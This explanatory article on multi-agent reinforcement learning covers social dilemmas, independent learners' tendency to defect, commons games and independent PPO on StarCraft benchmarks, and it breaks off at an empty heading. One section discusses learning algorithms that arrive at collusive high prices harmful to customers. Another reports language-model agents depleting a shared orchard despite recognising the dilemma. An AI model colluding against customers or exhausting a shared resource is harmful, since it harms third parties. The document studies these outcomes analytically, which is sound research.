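# When independently trained learners cooperate or collude without being designed to

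## What is the defection finding, and what would count as an exception?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours actions that led to higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs, called agents, into one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The simplest arrangement uses independent learners, which each run their own learning algorithm, update only from their own observations and rewards, and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe this as a kind of bounded rationality in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, because the agents don't reason about one another's learning. Each agent experiences the others' learning only as changes in its environment.

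The defection finding is that independent learners in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, tend to settle on an outcome in which everybody does worse than they could have done together. A few of the apparent exceptions come from simulated markets, where "cooperation" between two sellers means high prices for their customers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

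The standard model of the conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story later.

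Silence is the cooperative move and confession is defection. All the arithmetic below uses the following payoffs from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), with the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, R is the reward for mutual cooperation (here 3), T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating against a defector (0), and P is the punishment for mutual defection (1). Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both players defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only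 its own choice.

A player may defect out of greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator (T > R), or fear, the wish not to be exploited (P > S). For a game to count as a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues require at least one of the two, together with R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition ensures that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. As Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) set out in *Fairness over Equality*, greed alone gives the game of Chicken, fear alone gives the Stag Hunt, and both together give the prisoner's dilemma.

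In a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Two selfish learners who end up cooperating there have solved a problem of trust, which is much less surprising than if they had cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers also want richer settings than a two-by-two table. In a gridworld dilemma, also called a sequential social dilemma, players move around a small map for many steps, and no single step amounts to cooperating or defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies, which are rules that map observations to actions. The researcher picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam at its rival, and counts policies below one threshold as cooperative and policies above another as defecting. The two kinds of policy then play each other, and their average long-run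 rewards fill in a two-by-two table. The map is a dilemma if that table satisfies the inequalities above.

### What repetition makes possible

Players who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection. In theory, though, they still defect in every round if both know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect then. Nothing done in round nine can therefore affect round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

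The argument has no last round to start from when the game may always continue. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ stands for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round. Now suppose both players follow grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

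$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P} \;=\; \frac{5-3}{5-1} \;=\; \frac{1}{2}.$$

In *Lecture 15* of an MIT game theory course, Ozdaglar (2010) gets the same one half from a different payoff table, then proves the general result, the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others can force on it is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. With the table above, the theorem covers full cooperation and every achievable mixture of moves that gives both players more than 1 per round.

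The theorem allows so many equilibria that it is nearly useless for predicting what learners will do. Permanent defection is still one of them. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that equilibrium analysis alone cannot determine which equilibrium a population will reach. Grim trigger also needs memory, because an agent whose observations contain nothing about earlier rounds cannot carry out a threat, however patient it is.

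### Two ways of learning

Q-learning keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After acting, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, written as δ above. Suppose an agent has no memory, and so only one situation to learn about, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Its estimates are 20 for cooperating and 18 for defecting. It cooperates, its partner defects, and it receives 0. The bracket equals 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, so the estimate for cooperating drops from 20 to 19.8, while the estimate for defecting stays at 18. After eleven such rounds in a row, the estimate for cooperating is below 18, and from then on the agent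 rates defection higher.

An agent that always took the action it rated highest might never learn that another was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and picks at random among all its actions with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it plays its top-rated action 95% of the time. Leibo and colleagues started ε at 1, so the agent acted entirely at random, and lowered it steadily to 0.1.

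Policy-gradient methods can do without the table of values and adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where η is the step size and the advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. Let a single number θ set the probability of cooperating at 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and start at θ = 0, an even chance. Against a partner who also cooperates half the time, the average reward is 2.25. The agent defects, happens to meet a cooperator, and earns 5, so A = 2.75. The gradient term for defecting is −0.5. With η = 0.1, θ falls to about −0.14 and the probability of cooperating slips from 50% to 46.6%.

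Defecting earns more on average, not just in a single lucky round. If the partner cooperates with probability q regardless of history, cooperating earns 3q and defecting earns 1 + 4q. Raising the learner's own probability of cooperating therefore changes its expected reward at the rate −(1 + q), which is negative for every q. A memoryless learner that follows this gradient can only end up defecting.

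### How firm the finding is

When the learners have memory, the outcome is no longer obvious in advance, so the finding rests on experiments. Piche and colleagues trace it to work on small neural networks by Sandholm and Crites in 1996 and, for policy gradients, to Foerster and colleagues in 2018. Piche and colleagues then tested whether language models, which start with a good deal of human cooperativeness, would also learn to defect. They trained several open models on ten-round games, removing the name of the game and relabelling the moves A and B. Every model's payoff started above the mutual-defection level and drifted down towards it. In one set of runs, which trained a Qwen model with standard reinforcement learning, every run finished with a payoff of 1.0 per round, compared with 3 for cooperation.

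The experiment's fixed length of ten rounds probably doesn't explain the defection. A known last round invites the backward argument given earlier, but Piche and colleagues saw no difference in practice between fixed and random lengths. The models also trained by self-play, with one set of weights in both seats, which is a little different from two agents that learn separately. If anything, self-play should help cooperation, since the two players' strategies can hardly diverge.

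Wolfe and Plotkin give the clearest account of why learners come to defect. In their game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. A strategy consists of two probabilities: p, of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. One more unit of cooperation loses a player c and brings back b(p − q), so a selfish learner gains by cooperating more only if its partner's p − q exceeds c/b. In their main simulations c/b was one half, and the 2,500 agents began with random strategies, whose average p − q is zero. Cooperating more therefore lowered an agent's payoff at first, so forgiveness (q) collapsed, and when all agents learned at the same speed, the whole population ended up defecting unconditionally.

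When learning speeds varied, however, the same selfish rule led to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and payoffs were nearly the best the group could get. The slow learners had kept their high reciprocity long enough for it to start raising their payoffs. The result does not apply directly to independent learners, because each agent here follows the exact gradient of its payoff against the entire population, which requires more knowledge than an independent learner has, but it shows that selfishness alone does not force defection.

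Something similar holds for pairs. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, a 2026 survey, maps the outcomes for two learners in the dilemma. Depending on the learning rate and the discount factor, they reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection. Mutual defection is a strong tendency with known exceptions, so *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) is about right to say that independent learning *often* drives mutual defection unless somebody changes the rewards.

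### Three tests for an exception

If defection is only a tendency, a report of cooperating learners could mean several things, and three questions separate them.

Cooperation in a gridworld counts as an exception only if an agent could have gained by defecting, so the payoffs have to be checked. A Schelling diagram does this for larger groups by plotting what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other players who cooperate. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes one for each of nine gridworlds. Six showed fear, an incentive to defect when others defect, but in those six an agent did better by cooperating when everyone else cooperated, as in a Stag Hunt. The diagrams depend on which trained policies represent "cooperator" and "defector", so a better defecting policy might still have earned more than cooperating.

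*Did the learners have only their own rewards?* If each player in the table above received the sum of both payoffs, each would get 6 from mutual cooperation, 5 if only one defected and 2 from mutual defection, so neither greed nor fear would favor defection. Summing rewards has a large effect in practice. In a game by Piche and colleagues, two players negotiate over ten coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Agents trained on their own reward earned 27.5 per round, while agents trained by the same algorithm on the summed reward earned 49.9. In SocialJax's river-cleaning game, the corresponding returns were 0 and 970.

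A learner's training can use its partner's information as well as its partner's reward. Piche and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment, which scored 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma. Because this method gives each learner its partner's advantages during training, its agents are not independent learners, and their cooperation is not an exception to the defection finding.

To test whether a cooperative outcome survives a best response, researchers can freeze one of the trained agents and train a new one against it to maximize only its own reward. If the new agent profits by defecting, the original pair cooperated only because they had not found that gain. The summed-reward negotiators do badly by this standard. Against agents trained on their own individual rewards, they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment hold up far better.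 A selfish learner trained against a frozen copy of one ended up cooperating, because the copy responded greedily to greedy play.

Whether a player can profit overall by changing its strategy is a different question from whether defecting gains more in a single round. Two grim-trigger players could each get 5 instead of 3 by defecting in any round, but neither would profit once later rounds count. Two cooperators without memory are never stable in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a newcomer that replaces one of them can defect every round and get 5 each time while its frozen partner keeps cooperating. When the search for a best response itself uses reinforcement learning, failure to find a profitable deviation is evidence of stability, but not proof.

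### High prices and collusion

The same distinction matters legally and economically in markets, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting. The competitive benchmark is the static Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing only its own price in a single round. Prices above it, or auction bids below the corresponding level, are supracompetitive regardless of what caused them.

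Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, use "collusion" in a stricter sense, only for firms that respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. The firms' behaviour must therefore depend on past prices, and a firm that deviates must earn less discounted profit than one that complies.

Imagine two pairs of sellers, all charging the high price and earning 3 per round, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first pair plays grim trigger. A seller who undercuts gets 5 once and 1 thereafter, a discounted average of 1.4 per round instead of 3, so the threat of punishment keeps the price high. In the second pair, each seller has a poor estimate of what undercutting would earn, and neither reacts to the other. A seller who undercut would get 5 every round until its rival's policy changed.

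Customers pay the same in both markets and the price records are identical, but only the first pair colludes in the strict sense. Pai and colleagues list several ways learning algorithms could end up like the second pair, including exploration effects and optimisation that stops before reaching a good policy. A regulator would want to know which case it was facing, because removing the threat of punishment would not change the second pair's behaviour.

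Three results are the leading candidates for an exception. Leibo and colleagues found that independent learners in a fruit-gathering gridworld were less aggressive when apples were plentiful. Independent PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update and runs separately for every agent, has scored well on tasks where a team has to coordinate. Independent Q-learners in repeated simulated markets have arrived at high prices and low bids, and in the best-known pricing study they temporarily retaliated after a price cut.

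## Do independent learners cooperate when resources are abundant?

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained two deep Q-learners, agents that keep their Q-estimates in a neural network instead of a table, on a game called Gathering. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back a fixed time after an agent picks it. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a rival from the map for a while. A hit earns no points and takes none from the victim, so the only reason to fire at a rival is to have the apples to oneself until it returns.

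Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a zapped agent stayed out of the game. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both agents spent on the map. Agents fired a lot when apples were scarce or removal was long, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training. After that, the firing rate almost always rose if it changed at all, so agents with plentiful apples seem to have stayed peaceful because they had no reason to become aggressive, rather than because they learned to cooperate.

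### Was there anything to gain by zapping?

To find out what kind of game the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues made a two-by-two table of cooperators' and defectors' average scores for each combination of regrowth time and removal time. They call this table an empirical payoff matrix. They took the "cooperators" from settings with plentiful apples and short removal, and the "defectors" from settings with scarce apples and long removal.

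Where the matrix was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Greed gave agents a reason to be aggressive because they could remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear gave them another, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents each get some because they tend to take turns zapping each other.

Other settings were not dilemmas. In some matrices, neither greed nor fear gave agents a reason to defect, and in others mutual peace gave no higher reward than mutual aggression. In the richest settings, which Leibo and colleagues call "paradisiacal", apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, so an agent could not collect more by removing its rival.

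As with Schelling diagrams, the result depends on which policies are chosen. Every matrix uses policies from the same two pools, even for settings in which those policies never trained, so a defector that learned under scarcity may waste time firing when apples are plentiful.

### A toy harvest

A toy model, which is not part of the experiment, illustrates how abundance removes the incentive to zap. Two agents can each harvest at most 1 apple per step. R apples grow per step, the agents split them evenly, and any they leave behind are lost. Zapping takes 2 steps, during which the zapper harvests nothing, and removes the rival for the next 10 steps.

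With R = 2, each agent already harvests 1 apple per step, its maximum. An agent that zaps its rival therefore gains nothing and loses 2 apples during the two steps it spends aiming. With R = 1, each agent harvests half an apple per step while they share and 1 when alone. Zapping the rival then brings 5 extra apples over ten steps alone, in exchange for missing 1 apple while aiming.

| Apples grown per step (R) | Zapper's gain | Zapper's cost | Zapper's net result | Net result for the pair |
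|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −12 |
| 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | −8 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1 | −6 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | +4 | 0 |

Between R = 1 and R = 2, the gain is 10(1 − R/2) and the cost is 2 × R/2, so the two are equal at R = 10/6, or about 1.67. If zapping takes c steps and removes the rival for T steps, the switch comes at

$$R^{*} = \frac{2T}{T+c}.$$

Raising the removal time from 10 steps to 25 moves the switch from 1.67 to 1.85, so zapping is worthwhile over a wider range of conditions. This matches the greater aggression that Leibo and colleagues saw when removal lasted longer. However long removal lasts, though, the switch stays below 2, because an agent that can already collect as much as it can handle gains nothing by removing the other.

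The last column shows whether the agents face a dilemma or only a fight over apples. At R = 1.5, the zapper gains 1 apple while the pair loses 6, because half an apple per step goes unpicked for twelve steps. At R = 1, a lone agent picks everything that grows, so a single zap only moves apples from one agent to the other. The pair loses apples only if both agents stop to aim at once.

Abundance therefore makes peace serve the agents' self-interest, mostly by removing the gain from defecting. The peaceful policies were not robustly cooperative either. When Leibo and colleagues put them into the scarce settings that were prisoner's dilemmas, an aggressive partner exploited them.

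### Peace through not knowing how to fight

Some agents refrained from zapping even where it would probably have earned them more reward. Agents with smaller neural networks were less aggressive at every level of scarcity tested, according to *Understanding Agent Cooperation* by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), a plain-language account of the work for the AI laboratory DeepMind. This is probably because zapping takes more skill. An agent has to track a moving rival and aim at it, whereas it can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player. If a larger network in the same setting learns to benefit from zapping, an agent playing a best response would not show the smaller network's restraint.

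Patience also made the agents more aggressive, whereas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it favors cooperation, because patient players have more to lose from punishment. An agent that zaps its rival in Gathering gives up apples now to pick more later. In the toy model with R = 1, an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 would value the ten steps alone at 0.79 apples and the two steps of aiming at 0.85, so it would not zap. At the factor of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used by default, zapping is clearly worthwhile.

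In the second game, Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward. The reward is larger if both are close, because two wolves can guard the carcass better than one. The trained wolves hunted together more often as the bonus for a joint capture and the distance within which wolves shared the reward increased. Some pairs met first and then chased the prey together. In others, the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner.

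A wolf that waits collects the bonus in its own score, so cooperating in Wolfpack can directly raise that score. The wolves still did not share a single reward, and depending on the settings, the empirical payoff matrix was a prisoner's dilemma, a game of Chicken or a Stag Hunt. Larger networks made the wolves more cooperative but the apple pickers less so. In both games, the agents used the extra capacity for the behaviour that requires keeping track of the other agent, which is hunting together in Wolfpack and zapping in the apple-picking game.

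### When the agents can use up the plenty

Apples in Gathering grow back on a timer, however many the agents pick. The regrowth of most natural resources depends on how much is left, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) builds this into a commons game. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple if there are more than four apples within two squares, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. A thinned-out patch can therefore take ten times as long to recover as a full one, and a bare patch stays bare until the episode ends.

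The agents were again independent deep Q-learners with a beam, which here removed a rival for 25 steps. For roughly the first 900 training episodes, they behaved like the peaceful pairs in Gathering. Apples stayed plentiful, the agents found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it, and the total harvest was close to its peak.

But the apples had lasted only because the agents were bad at picking them. As the agents got better, they picked every apple on the map by about halfway through each episode, and at their worst they collected less than half as many as when they moved at random. Even when abundance left them no reason to zap rivals, each agent still had a reason to pick the next apple before another agent did.

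From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its early level, while the agents became steadily more violent. They first learned to zap each other when apples were very scarce, then began doing so even when apples were more plentiful. Zapped agents were off the map and couldn't pick apples, so the remaining ones could harvest freely without wiping out the stock. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the zapping beam, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) also attributes the resource's survival to agents excluding their competitors rather than restraining themselves.

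Some zapping in this game helped the group by thinning out the harvesters, so not every use of the beam should count as defection. But late in training, an agent earned more by zapping than by abstaining, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for every agent to zap. The group collected the most when seven agents abstained and the rest zapped, which means selfish learning produced more zapping than was best for the group.

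Agents did learn restraint when they received its benefits themselves. An agent alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal sustainable harvest. In another run, only one of twelve agents had a working beam. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and kept the apples there healthy, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map.

### Restraint in a simulated fishery

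Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, offer a more serious candidate for learned restraint. They trained independent PPO agents as boats in a fishery and varied the abundance of fish. Each boat chose an effort between 0 and 1, saw only its own last effort and catch, and earned only what it caught. Let S be the stock at which an unfished population settles. N boats at full effort take a fraction N/(2S) of the fish each step, and a nearly empty stock multiplies what is left by e^r, where r is the growth rate. Full effort by everybody is therefore sustainable only if

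$$S > \frac{e^{r}}{2(e^{r}-1)}\,N,$$

which is about 0.79 per boat when r = 1. Above that line the boats cannot wipe out the fish even if they try, and avoiding depletion proves nothing about cooperation. They can still keep the stock so low that everybody's catch is poor.

Fleets of 32 and 64 boats avoided depletion only when the stock was above the level needed for safety, and every boat fished at or near full effort. Fleets of 8 and 16 avoided depletion below that level, with most boats fishing at between one third and two thirds of full effort. Four boats with half the stock needed for safety fished at an average of about 40% effort.

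Self-interest can explain most of this restraint. If we ignore discounting and assume that each boat holds its effort steady, the model's equations give the largest group catch when all four boats fish at about 34% effort. When all four fish at about 43%, no boat gains by changing its own effort. The learned level of 40% is closer to this selfish level. If the other three boats stayed at 40%, a boat that raised its effort to its best level would catch only about 4% more, and one that went to full effort would destroy the stock and its own income. In a small fleet, much of the damage from overfishing falls on the boat that causes it, but that share shrinks as the fleet grows.

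Danassis and colleagues next let the boats see a number that cycled through a fixed sequence and was unrelated to the fish. Four boats used it to take turns, with two fishing on odd numbers and the other two on even ones. With this signal, fleets of 32 and 64 boats also avoided depletion below the line. Their rewards had not changed, so their earlier failure must have been partly a failure to coordinate. Turn-taking could be a real exception to the defection finding, but only if a boat could profit by fishing out of turn. Training a new selfish boat against frozen copies of the others would show whether it could. The signal mattered most when fish were scarce, and it raised the total catch by less than 10% in the most abundant settings.

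### Newer experiments that vary the supply

Researchers still use Gathering, but they don't always vary how quickly resources regrow. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) fixes the regrowth time at 25 steps, so its version cannot show how abundance affects aggression. Several 2026 experiments vary the supply, but they use agents built on language models instead of Q-learners trained from scratch.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) has the cleanest design. Its agents draw on a shared energy reserve, and only the reserve's regeneration rate changes between conditions. Demand stays at 11 units. The reserve can replace up to 13.75 units in the abundant condition and up to 10 or 9.17 in the two scarce ones. The abundant condition serves as the control because agents can meet all their demand without running the reserve down, so present use doesn't conflict with future supply.

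Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found a strong effect of abundance in a different kind of game. Seven agents, each using a small language model, repeatedly chose whether to use a resource of limited capacity. Using it was the better choice if demand stayed within capacity; otherwise, staying away was better. Varied, adaptive agents almost never overloaded the resource when its capacity exceeded about 60% of the group's size. When capacity was below about half the group's size, they overloaded it more often than simple agents that flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity. Abundance made coordination easier, but because the better choice depended entirely on how many others used the resource, the game was a congestion problem rather than a social dilemma and didn't test whether agents would forgo a gain.

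*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in another commons game, OpenHarvest, where apples of different colours and ripeness grow back at different rates and the agents have to discover the rules by playing. Teams of five identical models played the same map five times and kept notes between attempts. Every team eventually exhausted the apples. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, described the dilemma explicitly in its notes, but its teams still depleted the orchard. In mixed teams, a single cooperative agent could not prevent the collapse, because the others could pick the apples it left.

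## Why does independent PPO succeed on team tasks, and does the success carry over to mixed motives?

Danassis and colleagues trained fishing-boat agents with independent PPO (IPPO), rewarding each agent only for its own catch. IPPO became known for its high scores on team tasks, where all agents receive the same reward and none can gain at another's expense. Those scores were surprising because learners that treat their teammates as part of the environment would be expected to coordinate poorly. But an algorithm can produce agents that coordinate well with teammates and still don't give up gains that would hurt others.

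### How PPO limits an update

Collecting experience is slow, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on the same batch. With a plain policy gradient, this often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, made reuse workable by maximizing a clipped objective, averaged over the batch:

$$L(\theta) = \text{average of } \min\Big(r(\theta)\,A,\;\; \text{clip}\big(r(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,A\Big), \qquad r(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

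The ratio r is an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, so it starts at 1. A is the advantage, as before. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, or 0.8 to 1.2 with the usual ε of 0.2.

The agent from the earlier policy-gradient example cooperated half the time, happened to defect against a cooperator, and got an advantage of 2.75. With a step size of 0.1, the first pass over this experience raises its probability of defecting from 50% to 53.4%. This is the same as the plain policy-gradient step, because clipping has no effect while the ratio r is near 1. The second pass raises the probability to 56.8% and the third to 60.1%, which puts r just above 1.2. The clipped term, and therefore the minimum, then stays at 1.2 × 2.75 = 3.3 however much further the probability rises, so the gradient is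 zero and a fourth pass changes nothing. Without clipping, ten passes over this one lucky round would have raised the probability of defecting to 77%.

Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose the advantage had been −2.75, but other data in the batch had pushed the ratio up to 1.3. The unclipped term is −3.575 and the clipped term is −3.3. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a slope, so the agent can undo the mistake.

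Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping.

### A critic that sees only what the agent sees

To estimate advantages, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. In IPPO, as Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, set it up, the critic V makes its prediction from one agent's local observation z. After every step, the algorithm compares the prediction with what happened:

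$$\delta = r + \gamma V(z') - V(z)$$

Here r is the reward, not the probability ratio. Suppose the critic predicted 10, the agent received 0.5, and the critic now predicts 11. With γ = 0.99, the surprise δ is 0.5 + 10.89 − 10 = 1.39, so the step went better than expected. The advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, with each step weighted about 6% less than the one before.

MAPPO, or multi-agent PPO, differs from independent PPO only in that its critic also receives information about the whole environment during training. Each agent still acts on its own observations. Comparing the two algorithms therefore tests whether this extra information helps.

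### The StarCraft results

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI and sees only its surroundings. The team shares one reward. IPPO beat published MAPPO results on three hard maps. On one of these, corridor, six units have to hold a narrow passage against 24, and IPPO had a median win rate of 80%, compared with 0% for MAPPO.

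They also tested IPPO with parts of the algorithm removed. Without any clipping, it did poorly on all six maps they studied. Clipping the policy update was essential, while a similar clip on the critic's updates helped only on some maps. The unclipped version still did worse when they lowered its learning rate, so clipping does more than slow learning down. They argue that clipping limits how much each policy can change per update, which makes the environment each agent faces change more slowly as its teammates learn. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't measure how much the environment changes.

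MAPPO had performed poorly mostly because of how it was tuned. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tuned both MAPPO and independent PPO and found them nearly equal on most maps. The table gives median win rates in per cent from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2021).

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | MAPPO with separate networks, 2021 |
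|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 82.2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 8.95 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 37.8 |

Yu and colleagues also found that MAPPO did worse when it reused data too often or when ε was 0.2 or higher. They too suspect that large policy changes destabilize the other agents' learning. Central information did help in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, IPPO and MAPPO scored about the same, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO 20.8.

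The benchmark itself has also been criticized, because SMAC battles start from fixed positions with fixed teams. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only their own ID and the time. These agents could do little more than replay a memorized sequence of moves, yet they still won often on many maps. They failed to learn a good policy on only four maps, but those four include all three in the table, so the criticism weakens IPPO's average results more than its best-known ones. Ellis and colleagues then built a harder version with random teams and starting positions, and IPPO and MAPPO again performed almost identically on it.

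IPPO is still a standard baseline. In *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), it beat MAPPO in three of eight battle scenarios. A central critic predicted the outcome much better where enemies started out of sight, but had little or no advantage where local observations were enough. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a newer method that tries to identify which agents earned the team's reward beat every other method tested on SMACv2. IPPO also depends on frequent reward. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), it never won a battle on three SMAC maps when the reward was sparse, including an easy map on which Yu and colleagues' version had won every time.

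High scores on these benchmarks may not require much coordination under uncertainty. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 team scenarios. In more than half of the scenarios, agents that reacted only to their current observations did as well as agents with memory.

### Why a shared reward makes selfish updates add up

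Let J be the team's expected reward, which depends on the parameters θ₁, …, θₙ of all n agents. Each agent takes a small step along the gradient of J with respect to its own parameters. Those individual gradients are the blocks of a single vector, the full gradient of J. When all the agents step at once, the team as a whole is therefore climbing J, although nobody calculates anything about anybody else's parameters. For a small step size η, the change in the team's reward is about

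$$\Delta J \approx \eta \sum_i \lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} J \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

If each agent has its own reward Jᵢ, the blocks come from different functions. The group's total W = J₁ + … + Jₙ then changes by about

$$\Delta W \approx \eta \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} W \cdot \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i,$$

and a term in this sum is negative whenever the change that raises an agent's own reward lowers the total.

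The prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, illustrates this. Let p be a player's probability of cooperating and q its partner's. In the team version, each player receives the sum of both payoffs. Both players start at 50% and move their probabilities by 0.1 times the slope.

| | Team game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a player's reward in its own p | 3 − 2q | −(1 + q) |
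| Slope at the start | +2 | −1.5 |
| Probability of cooperating after one step | 70% | 35% |
| Sum of the two original payoffs (4.5 at the start) | 5.22 | 3.86 |

In the dilemma, each player follows the gradient of its own payoff, and both end up with less, 1.93 each instead of 2.25. A selfish learner's gradient omits the term 4 − q, which is what a unit of extra cooperation is worth to the partner. A better critic or a tighter clip can't restore that term, because the omission is not an estimation error. PPO's first step on new data is an ordinary policy-gradient step, and clipping only makes the learner follow its own incentive more steadily.

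In this symmetric game, the two selfish slopes happen to form the gradient of a single function, −(p + q + pq), which peaks when both players always defect. In a team task, by contrast, the function the agents jointly climb is guaranteed to be the team's own reward.

Even then, the agents may settle on the worse outcome. Suppose two agents get 4 each for hunting a stag together, −2 each if only one of them tries, and 1 each if neither does. If an agent's partner hunts with probability q, hunting changes the agent's expected payoff by 9q − 3. So if both start out hunting less than a third of the time, both learn not to hunt, although their interests are identical. Researchers call this relative overgeneralization, where agents judge an action by its results with partners who aren't yet doing their part. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO was prone to it in a Stag Hunt with a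 penalty, and concluded that the SMAC maps they had tested probably don't contain the problem.

All these slopes assume that neither player reacts to earlier moves. If partners reciprocate strongly enough, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, the gradient of a player's own payoff can point towards cooperation.

### The same algorithm with separate rewards

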